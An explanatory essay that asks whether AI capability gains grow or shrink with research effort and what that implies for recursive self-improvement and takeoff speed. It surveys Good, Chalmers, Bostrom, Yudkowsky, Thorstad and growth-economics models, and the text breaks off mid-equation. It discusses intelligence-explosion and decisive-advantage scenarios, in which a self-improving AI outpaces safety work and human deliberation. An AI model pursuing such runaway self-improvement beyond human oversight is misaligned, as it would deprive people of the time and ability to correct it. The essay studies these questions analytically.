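# Whether Intelligence Improvement Is Convex in Design Effort, and What That Means for Recursive Self-Improvement

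## What the question asks and how to read the curve

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this keeps AI progress accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. If each round helps the next one less than the round before, progress speeds up only temporarily. Which of these happens depends largely on how much improvement a given amount of research produces, and on whether that improvement grows or shrinks as the systems get better.

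A weak form of recursive self-improvement already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The article, co-written by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, puts the resulting productivity gains below the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though probably close to it with the newest systems.

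### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

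The premises support a weaker conclusion. Even if the first ultraintelligent machine designs a better one, we can't infer how much better it is, or whether its own successor will improve on it by as much. The new machine is a better designer, but it also faces a harder job, because its predecessor has already made the improvements that were easiest to find. An explosion requires the designer's advantage to outweigh the rise in difficulty in every round, and the claim that one would "unquestionably" follow assumes this without arguing for it.

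Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would stop the process, but thought it "odds on" that it has none, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Even without a ceiling, improvement can continue forever and still become very slow if every step takes more design effort than the last.

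The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing step as a premise in *The Singularity* (2010). His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the "most crucial assumption" in the argument and shows how it might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Over the whole infinite sequence, those gains compound to only about 21%, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would.

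Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the gap into a quantitative question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky sketched an "intelligence fizzle" for k below 1, a gradual "combustion" for k slightly above 1, and an explosion for k well above 1. He said explicitly that the behaviour of uranium is not evidence about minds. The comparison shows only that the same feedback loop can have very different outcomes depending on the value of k, and Good never estimated the equivalent value for intelligence.

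### The basic terms

Design effort is the research work that goes into improving AI, whether done by people or AI systems, and is measured in researcher-equivalents. A thousand AI copies that each do half as much research as a person count as five hundred researcher-equivalents. An earlier version of the term appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 account of an intelligence explosion, which *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) summarises. In Bostrom's account, the rate of progress depends on the quality-weighted design effort that goes in and on "recalcitrance", the amount of effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence.

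Returns are the improvement gained from one more unit of effort. On a graph of improvement against effort, a convex curve gets steeper, so each unit adds more than the one before, while a concave curve flattens, so each unit adds less. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and is usually described by its speed. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years.

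"Acceleration" is a more ambiguous word, as Thorstad points out. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 grows by a larger amount at each step, but its percentage growth rate is constant. Most definitions of an intelligence explosion require a percentage growth rate that keeps rising, which is a stronger condition.

### Three curves that look alike

Writers use "convex" and "accelerating" about three different graphs, and a good deal of disagreement comes from sliding between them.

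The effort curve plots improvement against all the research work done so far, not against time. The question of whether intelligence improvement is convex in design effort is about the shape of this curve.

The speed curve plots how fast the technology is improving against the level it has reached. It includes an assumption about who does the research, since a better system may do more work per month. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent mathematical models of recursive self-improvement commonly start from this relationship.

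The time curve plots capability against the calendar. It is the curve in news charts, and the one people care about in the end.

If a team puts in three equal blocks of effort, the blocks might yield 1, 2 and 4 units of improvement in the convex case, and 4, 2 and 1 in the concave case. If people do all the work at one block a year, both cases reach 7 units after three years, and in each case the curve of improvement over time has the same shape as the curve of improvement against effort.

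We now assume that the improved system supplies the next block. We also assume that the system starts at level 1, where it does exactly as much research as the team, and that its pace is proportional to its level. The first block takes twelve months. After that, a level-4 system needs three months per block and a level-8 system needs six weeks. The table extends both patterns by two more blocks.

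| Block | Convex: gain | Level after | Months taken | Gain per month | Concave: gain | Level after | Months taken | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 0.08 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 2 | 7 | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1.3 | 1 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.25 | 8.75 | 1.4 | 0.18 |

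The concave case is ahead for most of the way. It reaches level 8 after about 16 months, against 21 for the convex case, and between the first block and the second its speed rises two and a half times. Anyone watching at that point could reasonably think that an explosion had begun. Then it stalls, and it never passes level 9. The convex case looks sluggish for a year and a half before its later blocks crowd into a few months. (On paper it reaches infinity at month 24, so something in the real world would have to stop it earlier.)

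Progress can speed up for a time on the calendar even if the effort curve is concave, and it can stay slow for a long time even if the curve is convex. The curve's shape also depends on the scale used for "improvement", because a logarithmic scale can flatten a curve that bends upward on a linear one.

The example assumes that a block takes less time whenever the researcher is faster. Real rounds of improvement include training runs and experiments that may not speed up by the same factor, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, warns that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next. Fermi's reactor shows how much the length of a generation can matter. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last (k = 1.0006), and output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky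 notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Why a falling yield does not settle the matter

Research progress depends on both the number of researchers and how much each one produces. The most common objection to an intelligence explosion, that research gets harder, covers only the second factor. It may well be right about output per researcher, since in many fields each researcher now produces less progress than one did a generation ago, and AI would have to be a strange exception to escape the pattern.

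The pace of progress is the yield per researcher multiplied by the research work done per month. In the concave column above, the yield halves between the first and second blocks and again between the second and third. The pace still rises in the second block because the amount of research work grows fivefold, but it falls in the third because research work grows by only 40%.

Suppose that each doubling of a system's efficiency takes 50% more research than the one before, and that each doubling also doubles the automated workforce, because the same chips can now run twice as many copies. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third a little under seven. Progress accelerates even though each researcher achieves a smaller percentage improvement than before. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the same workforce growth gives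 doublings of 12, 18 and 27 months. The pace stays constant if the research required exactly doubles each time.

Most recent work centers on this comparison between what one round of progress supplies and what the next requires. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express it as the "returns to software R&D", usually written r, which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, when r is above 1, each doubling of research supplies more than the next requires; below 1, it supplies less. When the size of the workforce is proportional to the system's efficiency, r above 1 means that efficiency, measured on a linear scale, is a convex function of cumulative effort. The percentage yield per researcher falls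 whether r is above or below 1, so evidence of falling research productivity can't decide the question alone.

In computer chips, the two quantities moved in opposite directions. Thorstad cites an economic study in which research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving on schedule because the industry greatly increased its labour and capital. That extra effort had to come from people, whose numbers grow slowly, but an automated workforce might grow faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all AI research, the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge that workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow by that factor.

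None of this makes acceleration likely. Thorstad separates the yield of research from its supply, and he still expects falling yield to outweigh growing supply, because even a modest decline becomes very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through the case where difficulty rises exactly in step with intelligence, and finds that the two cancel and progress is linear.

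### What hangs on the answer

An intelligence explosion matters mainly because it would leave safety research, public deliberation and law less time to respond to each new level of capability, and AI can only partly speed these up. Chan and colleagues give the example of engineered viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Ord adds that bigger jumps between successive models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

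The curve also determines how much a head start matters. A three-month lead could give a decisive advantage over competitors and governments, or almost none. If a rival follows the path in the table three months behind the leader, the leader in the convex case is twice as capable as the rival at month 21 and eight times as capable shortly after month 23. In the concave case, the gap at that point is under 3%.

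The economics writer Noah Smith doubts, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), that this question is the right frame for AI safety. Ord's paper partly supports this doubt with a different argument. If automation made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would still arrive every year. A concave curve is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, though it would rule out the runaway case, in which the time left to respond keeps shrinking.

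### Which evidence bears on it

Long historical records, from the evolution of brains to crop yields and computer chips, come closest to showing the effort curve because they compare output with the effort that went in. But they aren't about AI, and people disagree about whether AI resembles these cases. Estimates from the history of AI software cover only a short period, in which computing power and the number of researchers grew together. Experiments, unlike historical records, can vary research effort while holding other things fixed, but they are usually small.

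Data from AI companies describe the self-improvement loop directly. Much of the data tracks change over time, such as rising benchmark scores or a growing share of code that AI writes. These trends depend on both the amount of research effort and how much improvement each unit of effort yields. Chan and colleagues argue that separating the two requires figures on how companies divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing for running AI researchers. Companies' reporting of such indicators is still patchy.

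Forecasting models turn assumed returns into a path over time, so their results depend on the shape assumed for those returns. Surveys and interviews, such as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), record what people close to the work expect. These people may draw on experience that no dataset captures, but their expectations are not measurements of the curve.

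## Arguments from principle about whether the next improvement gets harder

People argued about an intelligence explosion for decades before they had much data on AI research. Their arguments start from general claims about minds, research problems or computation, and try to infer how the difficulty of improving intelligence changes as intelligence increases. Most of them depend almost entirely on a single premise, which tends to be the one with the least support.

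### Equal gains in design ability

Chalmers turned Good's argument into a formal one. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its creator, and δ the gap in intelligence between the two. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

1. Each machine in the series creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless something (a disaster, say, or a decision not to build it) gets in the way.
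2. Enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, meaning a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
3. So once AI₁ exists, superintelligence follows unless something gets in the way.

The second premise is fairly safe if δ is a ratio, because gains of 10% per generation multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold over 49 generations. The first premise is harder to defend because it depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence.

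Chalmers weakens this requirement in two ways. First, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that we can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Second, it can apply to an ability other than intelligence, as long as we can build systems that have more of that ability than we do, and having more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. Other abilities would then rise along with programming to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers thinks such a correlation is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

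His evidence for the thesis is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and observes that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who designed a computer from someone who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example samples the curve at only one point, at the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Thorstad also objects that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Limiting the comparison to design ability doesn't fix the example, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his lead over the average person was small. The example therefore doesn't justify I. J. Good's "unquestionably", though Thorstad's objections leave the thesis unsupported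 rather than refuted.

Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries on his paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements converges to a limit. Chalmers replied that his premises stipulate a minimum step, so the improvements can't shrink in that way. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would satisfy the premise. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, and said that he had no conclusive argument of his own.

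He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains set a limit anyway. A defender of Good's argument can reply that machines have no such fixed limit. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about machines that doesn't follow from the form of the argument.

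### Reinvestment and recalcitrance

Yudkowsky sketches a different route to acceleration. Human discoveries such as farming, science and computers have compounded for thousands of years, but people could never spend the proceeds on bigger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could spend its gains on the equivalents of all three. Its growth should therefore run well above the human curve, which has been roughly exponential even without this kind of reinvestment. (He adds evidence from human evolution.)

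The argument identifies something that machines could do and people couldn't, but it doesn't establish how much a machine would gain by doing it. Yudkowsky's own sketch of the pessimistic case shows how small the gain could be. Suppose that w units of thinking yield an improvement of log(w), because the space of possible designs is exponentially large and the easy improvements are found first. With w = 1,000, the first round yields 6.908 (in natural logarithms). If the system adds that to its original effort and tries again, it gets 6.915. A third round gives 6.915 again, so the ability to reinvest adds almost nothing.

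Whether one AI could accelerate alone also depends on how much of the effort behind its improvement is its own. Yudkowsky describes a middle position, which he loosely attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, in which a single AI contributes very little compared with an economy of billions of people, so AI improves at the pace of the wider economy. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes a related point. Recursive self-improvement gives one project a runaway lead only if it is the fastest way to improve. If the system could improve faster by earning money and buying better chips, its progress would depend on everyone else's. This weakens the case for one machine accelerating alone, though returns could still be convex for the economy as a whole.

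Bostrom's 2014 argument is more explicit about returns. He divides the effort going into a system by its recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is effort (Bostrom's "optimization power") and R is recalcitrance. The equation is close to a definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without assumptions about how O and R behave. Bostrom assumes that the system's own contribution to O is proportional to its intelligence. To get an explosion, he also assumes that R is inversely proportional to intelligence, so that doubling a system's intelligence makes the next unit half as hard to gain.

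As Thorstad reports the result, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. We can reproduce those figures by assuming that the system starts out contributing as much as its human team, that the team's effort then stays constant, and that the team alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months. We can then easily change the assumption about recalcitrance while keeping everything else the same, including the initial speed.

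| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The times to the first doubling differ by a factor of two, but the times to a thousandfold gain differ by more than a factor of a thousand. The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption about R.

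Bostrom uses Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to support the view that improvement gets easier. If a roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, because the chip industry greatly expanded its research, and that chip capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

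Bostrom also lists reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. The system could absorb a huge library, move to much more hardware, or benefit from a single missing insight. Commenters in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of his book, thought the first two would probably be used up too early to matter. Developers who can easily improve a system with more text or more chips will do so long before it reaches human level. One commenter asked why a machine that reads extremely fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet by then. Large language models have since developed in much that way. A single missing insight is possible, but the same could be said of any technology.

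### Logarithmic returns

The computer scientist Ed Felten drew the opposite conclusion from chess, in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, while the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. (Elo is the standard measure of chess strength, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%.) Suppose that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponential gains in the designer's intelligence bring only linear gains in its performance as a designer. The speed of improvement is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

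dI/dt = c · log(I)

Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log T. A machine a million times as intelligent as the starting point improves only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent. Between time 100 and time 200, T log T grows by a factor of 2.3, compared with a factor of 2 for a straight line. Intelligence has no ceiling and its absolute rate of improvement never drops, but it does not explode because its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

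The derivation is sound, but its conclusion depends on whether machine design is like chess, and Felten says we can't know that for sure. He finds it very plausible from his knowledge of computational complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve as its resources grow, and thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict an explosion. His argument is a reasonable reply to Good's "unquestionably". It is less persuasive as evidence that machine design has logarithmic returns, partly because Elo measures the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale.

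Thorstad cites a study that compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. He concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the computer capacities it depends on, so those capacities would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

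These examples concern how much better a single system performs when it has more computing power. An AI company can also use a gain in efficiency to run more copies on the same chips, and more copies can do more work even if none of them is more intelligent. Chalmers similarly argues that greater speed and numbers alone could produce much of the effect of an intelligence explosion. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. This route would remain open even if returns to individual intelligence were logarithmic. Its weakness is that copies may repeat each other's work, and there is no general argument for how often they would.

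The hard intelligence hypothesis is a more general form of Felten's worry. It holds that any resource used to raise intelligence, including intelligence itself, yields less than proportional returns. Each generation of machines would then take longer to arrive than the last and improve on it by less. For example, the fourth machine might come a month after the third, and the eighth six months after the seventh. A fast takeoff requires the intervals between generations to get shorter, the improvements to get larger, or both.

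But rising difficulty alone doesn't imply longer intervals, since each generation may also put in more research effort than the last. The hypothesis also assumes that returns follow one curve throughout. They might just as well rise over some range of ability and fall over another, as they often do when someone learns a language or a company grows. The range just above human level matters most for forecasting takeoff.

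### Fishing out and bottlenecks

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and later catches take longer. He argues that nearly all research is like this beyond a certain point, that improving AI is research, and that improvements to AI will therefore become harder to find. In his view, replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the remaining ideas are harder to find whoever does the research. He grants a partial exception, since human research slows partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and machines handle large stocks of knowledge well.

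I think Thorstad is right that a change of researcher doesn't replenish the supply of easy improvements, though a new researcher might be able to reach different ones. Chalmers distinguishes "hill-climbing", in which a designer improves a system by small steps until no small step helps, from "hill-leaping", in which the designer sees a promising distant design and goes straight to it. More intelligent systems might also keep inventing new methods, so that the supply of easy improvements isn't fixed. Chalmers offers this as a plausible guess about the space of possible minds, which nobody has mapped. Thorstad's argument is better grounded because it generalises from how research usually goes, but we can conclude from it only that difficulty rises, not how fast.

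He argues that a single bottleneck is enough to hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, it can go at most ten times faster overall. He doubts that every part of AI development could speed up together. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time and may be getting close to the best possible designs, while better hardware requires mines, factories and a great deal of energy.

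The arithmetic is right as long as the division of the work stays the same. But a capable researcher who runs into a slow step will look for a way to shorten it, replace it or do without it. Yudkowsky makes this point with his reactor analogy. Uranium doesn't push out the control rod an engineer inserts, but a rational agent tries to get around whatever limits it. The attempt may fail, and some steps may have no substitute.

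Diminishing returns to each input also don't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a system can spend its efforts on better software or on more hardware, and its intelligence depends on the product of the two, each raised to some power. Suppose both powers are 0.6. Doubling the software alone raises intelligence by 52%, and so does doubling the hardware alone, so each input has diminishing returns. Doubling both raises intelligence by 130%, and in this model, that more-than-doubling is enough for intelligence to reach infinity in a finite time. If the stock of chips is fixed, only the software can grow, and its diminishing returns prevent an explosion.

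Thorstad's remaining argument is that sustained growth at an ever-rising percentage rate is extremely unusual, so we should consider it improbable until we have strong evidence for it. His example is world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite number of people by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. The example is a good warning against extending a curve just because it has fit so far. But it only partly supports his argument, because population growth did speed up for a long time before it slowed. Thorstad is arguing against growth through many orders of magnitude. Most of what he says would be consistent with a burst that ended after a hundredfold gain, which would still be an enormous event.

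### Limits of computation

Some critics think that theory rules out recursive self-improvement or severely restricts it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected many of these objections in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. They differ a good deal in what they imply about how intelligence grows with design effort.

Several arguments from principle concern ceilings. The speed of light and the supply of matter and energy limit what any computer can do. Some problems have no solution at any level of intelligence, and others, such as checkers, already have a perfect solution. So self-improvement has to end somewhere. But a ceiling far above us is compatible with any shape of curve below it. Yampolskiy accepts that we are obviously far from running out of matter for computers, and Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum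 possible intelligence.

Other objections are meant to prove that no program can make itself much more intelligent. Yampolskiy reports a result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about a program's algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest description that fully specifies it. If the first version of a self-improving program produces all the later ones without outside input, we can specify version n by giving the first version and the number n. Writing down n takes only about log n digits, so the complexity of version n grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Mahoney took this to mean that self-improvement can add very little knowledge.

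Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that it matters. The result applies to a program with no outside input, while a real system can read, run experiments and collect data. A program also doesn't have to become more complex in this sense to become more useful. A short program that finds an answer in a second is more useful than one of the same length that takes a century.

Yampolskiy also sketches his own proof that no program can give itself a new ability. Suppose a program that can't solve some problem rewrites its own code and can then solve it. The rewriting was a step towards the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that a student who can't solve an equation, takes a course and then solves it hasn't learned anything. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything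 that any version the program might turn into could solve, and on that reading the conclusion doesn't rule out self-improvement in the usual sense.

In a related argument, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argues that a machine of one computational class can't create a machine of a higher class. Chalmers answers that intelligence varies hugely within a class. If human minds are ordinary computations, so are the minds of mice, which puts mice and Einstein in the same class. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than we are without belonging to a higher class.

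The objections about rising difficulty are more relevant to convexity. A self-improving system has to check that each new version is better than the last. Yampolskiy points out that most changes are trade-offs, so a new version might be better at chess but worse at poker. He also notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. Initially harmless errors may build up over generations until they cause a failure. The difficulty of understanding the system may also grow faster than the system's ability to understand itself. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

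All of these could make each round of improvement take more effort than the one before, but Yampolskiy doesn't say how much more. He leaves open whether an advanced system would improve faster because it is more capable, or a new one would because it has more easy improvements left. This is essentially the question of convexity. A designer may also need less self-understanding than he suggests. Chalmers observes that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce capable systems without anyone understanding in detail how they work, and engineers now build the most capable AI systems this way.

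### A fixed step or a percentage

Much of the disagreement comes down to what a breakthrough does, and a very simple model is enough to show it. Let R be all the research done so far, and suppose that the intelligence of a system, I, depends only on R. Suppose also that the system does all the research, at a speed equal to its intelligence:

I = f(R), dR/dt = I

The function f is the effort curve. If it is a straight line, I = R, every breakthrough adds the same amount and intelligence grows exponentially. Now introduce diminishing returns by setting I = R^(1−ε), with ε between 0 and 1. Starting from R = 1, the solution is

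I = (1 + εt)^((1−ε)/ε)

Intelligence then grows only as a power of time. It grows as the square of time when ε = 1/3, linearly when ε = 1/2, and as the square root of time when ε = 2/3. If f is a logarithm, intelligence is still below 17 after a million units of time. If f is even slightly steeper than a straight line, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. Exponential growth occurs only at the boundary, where f is a straight line.

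Whether the model shows acceleration depends on which quantity we plot. This is one reason to hesitate before concluding that an explosion requires research to have no diminishing returns at all, which would make AI research very unusual. With ε = 1/2, intelligence grows linearly while accumulated research grows with the square of time, so growth accelerates if we measure how much the system knows but not if we measure its speed. In the logarithmic case, Felten's equation describes accumulated research, which grows as T log T, and intelligence grows only as the logarithm of that.

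More importantly, the model also treats the straight line, which has no diminishing returns, as the natural starting point and everything below it as the realistic case. On a straight line, a breakthrough adds a fixed number of units, however capable the system already is. Clever tricks in computing usually give proportional gains instead. A better algorithm might cut the cost of a calculation by 10%, whether the calculation costs a thousand dollars or a billion. Successive tricks then multiply, and the effort curve becomes exponential.

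To compare the two versions, we start both at I = 1 and let the first breakthrough raise I to 1.1. Each later breakthrough adds another 0.1 to I in the fixed-step version and raises I by another 10% in the percentage version. Each breakthrough takes one unit of research, and research still proceeds at speed I.

| Time | Fixed step: intelligence | Percentage step: intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
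| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 21 |
| 10.5 | 2.9 | past the point where the model gives infinity |

Two self-improving systems whose first breakthroughs are the same size would be hard to tell apart for a while. But if each later breakthrough adds a fixed amount of intelligence in one system and a percentage of its current intelligence in the other, the first grows exponentially while the second reaches infinity in a finite time.

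That doesn't make an explosion likely, because the percentage version assumes that the hundredth 10% trick is as easy to find as the first, and Thorstad's pond gives us good reason to doubt that. Suppose instead that each new trick requires the total amount of research to grow by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 5%, intelligence still reaches infinity in a finite time. If it is 10%, the same as the gain from the trick, growth is exponential. If it is 20%, growth is nearly linear. These cases correspond to values of r, the returns to software research, of about 2, exactly 1 and about 0.5. In all three, each trick gives a percentage gain and ideas get harder to find, so the two sides can agree on both points and still disagree about whether there will be an explosion.

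We can therefore reject the extreme positions without data. An explosion isn't guaranteed, because machines could keep designing better machines forever while progress slows down. The impossibility proofs don't rule one out either, since they depend on definitions that real systems needn't satisfy. Progress can also accelerate despite diminishing returns if they are mild enough. Physical limits would eventually stop any explosion, but not necessarily soon. We can't determine by reasoning alone whether the next 10% improvement takes 5% more research or 20% more. Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would count against it.

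## Growth equations that turn returns into a takeoff path

Most researchers who model takeoff now describe the curve of returns with a power law from growth economics. The power law has two exponents, one for how much researchers repeat each other's work and one for how quickly ideas get harder to find. We can use their values to calculate whether AI progress speeds up or slows down once AI does the research.

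### Three kinds of growth

Let A be the amount of research work that a given amount of computing yields, which rises as AI software improves. In the simplest feedback equation, the speed of improvement depends on a power of A:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k sets the pace and p sets the shape of the path. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1).

When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. It can still look impressive on a chart, since A grows as the square of time when p = 0.5. (When p = 0, it grows in a straight line.) When p is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises along with A, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite time, a finite-time singularity. If the initial growth rate is g, this happens at

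t* = 1 / ((p − 1)g)

With g = 10% a year and p = 1.5, t* is 20 years away. After ten years, A is 4 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times under exponential growth. After 18 years, it is 100 times its starting level, compared with 6 times. It then grows from 100 to 10,000 times its starting level in less than two more years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve all the way up. The curve only has to fit better than an exponential for some period. If the equation in this example held for 19 years and then failed, it would still have correctly described a 400-fold improvement.

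### Jones's research equation

The feedback equation doesn't explain why p has a particular value. Most modellers use an explanation that came from an attempt to correct a failed prediction about ordinary economies.

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research workforce would produce a higher percentage growth rate. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. In the notation now common in work on AI, its central equation is

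dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ reflects how much duplication reduces the gain from adding researchers. If the workforce doubles overnight, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^λ. With λ = 1 the pace doubles, but with λ = 0.6 it rises by only 52%, because some new researchers chase the same discoveries as the old ones or spend time coordinating with them.

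The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a workforce of constant size, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate falls by 29% if β = 0.5, by half if β = 1 and by three-quarters if β = 2. If β were zero, a constant workforce could sustain exponential growth forever, and any increase in its size would raise the growth rate permanently, a prediction Jones rejected.

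When β is above zero, a constant number of researchers makes ever slower percentage progress, so steady exponential growth requires a growing workforce. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology eventually grows at rate rn, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. For example, if r is 2 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 8% a year.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

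Now suppose that AI can do all of the research. The workforce is then the stock of computing, C, multiplied by the research work that each unit of computing yields:

L = C · A

We hold C fixed, so only better software can enlarge the workforce. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the feedback equation, with k = δC^λ and

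p = 1 + λ − β

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress harder, which divides that rate by 2^β.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity*, by the research group Epoch AI, derives the same threshold, and its central estimates of r for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. The stock of chips appears only in k. A company with twice as many chips would progress 2^λ times as fast from the same starting point, but with the same p, so extra chips can't turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one unless their number keeps growing.

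The literature uses the letter r for two things. In Ord's paper, r is the exponent that we call p, while Eth and Davidson and Epoch AI use it for λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, so they are easy to confuse, but away from the threshold they can differ a lot. With λ = 1, a value of λ/β = 0.5 means p = 0 and growth is linear, whereas p = 0.5 means A grows as the square of time. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use p differently, for the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles once.

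The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach a similar threshold by a different route. In their model, AI is a kind of capital, K, that society accumulates by investing part of its output. New ideas raise output, which pays for more capital, which does more research. Once AI has replaced people in every research task, the equation for ideas is

dA/dt = K · A^φ

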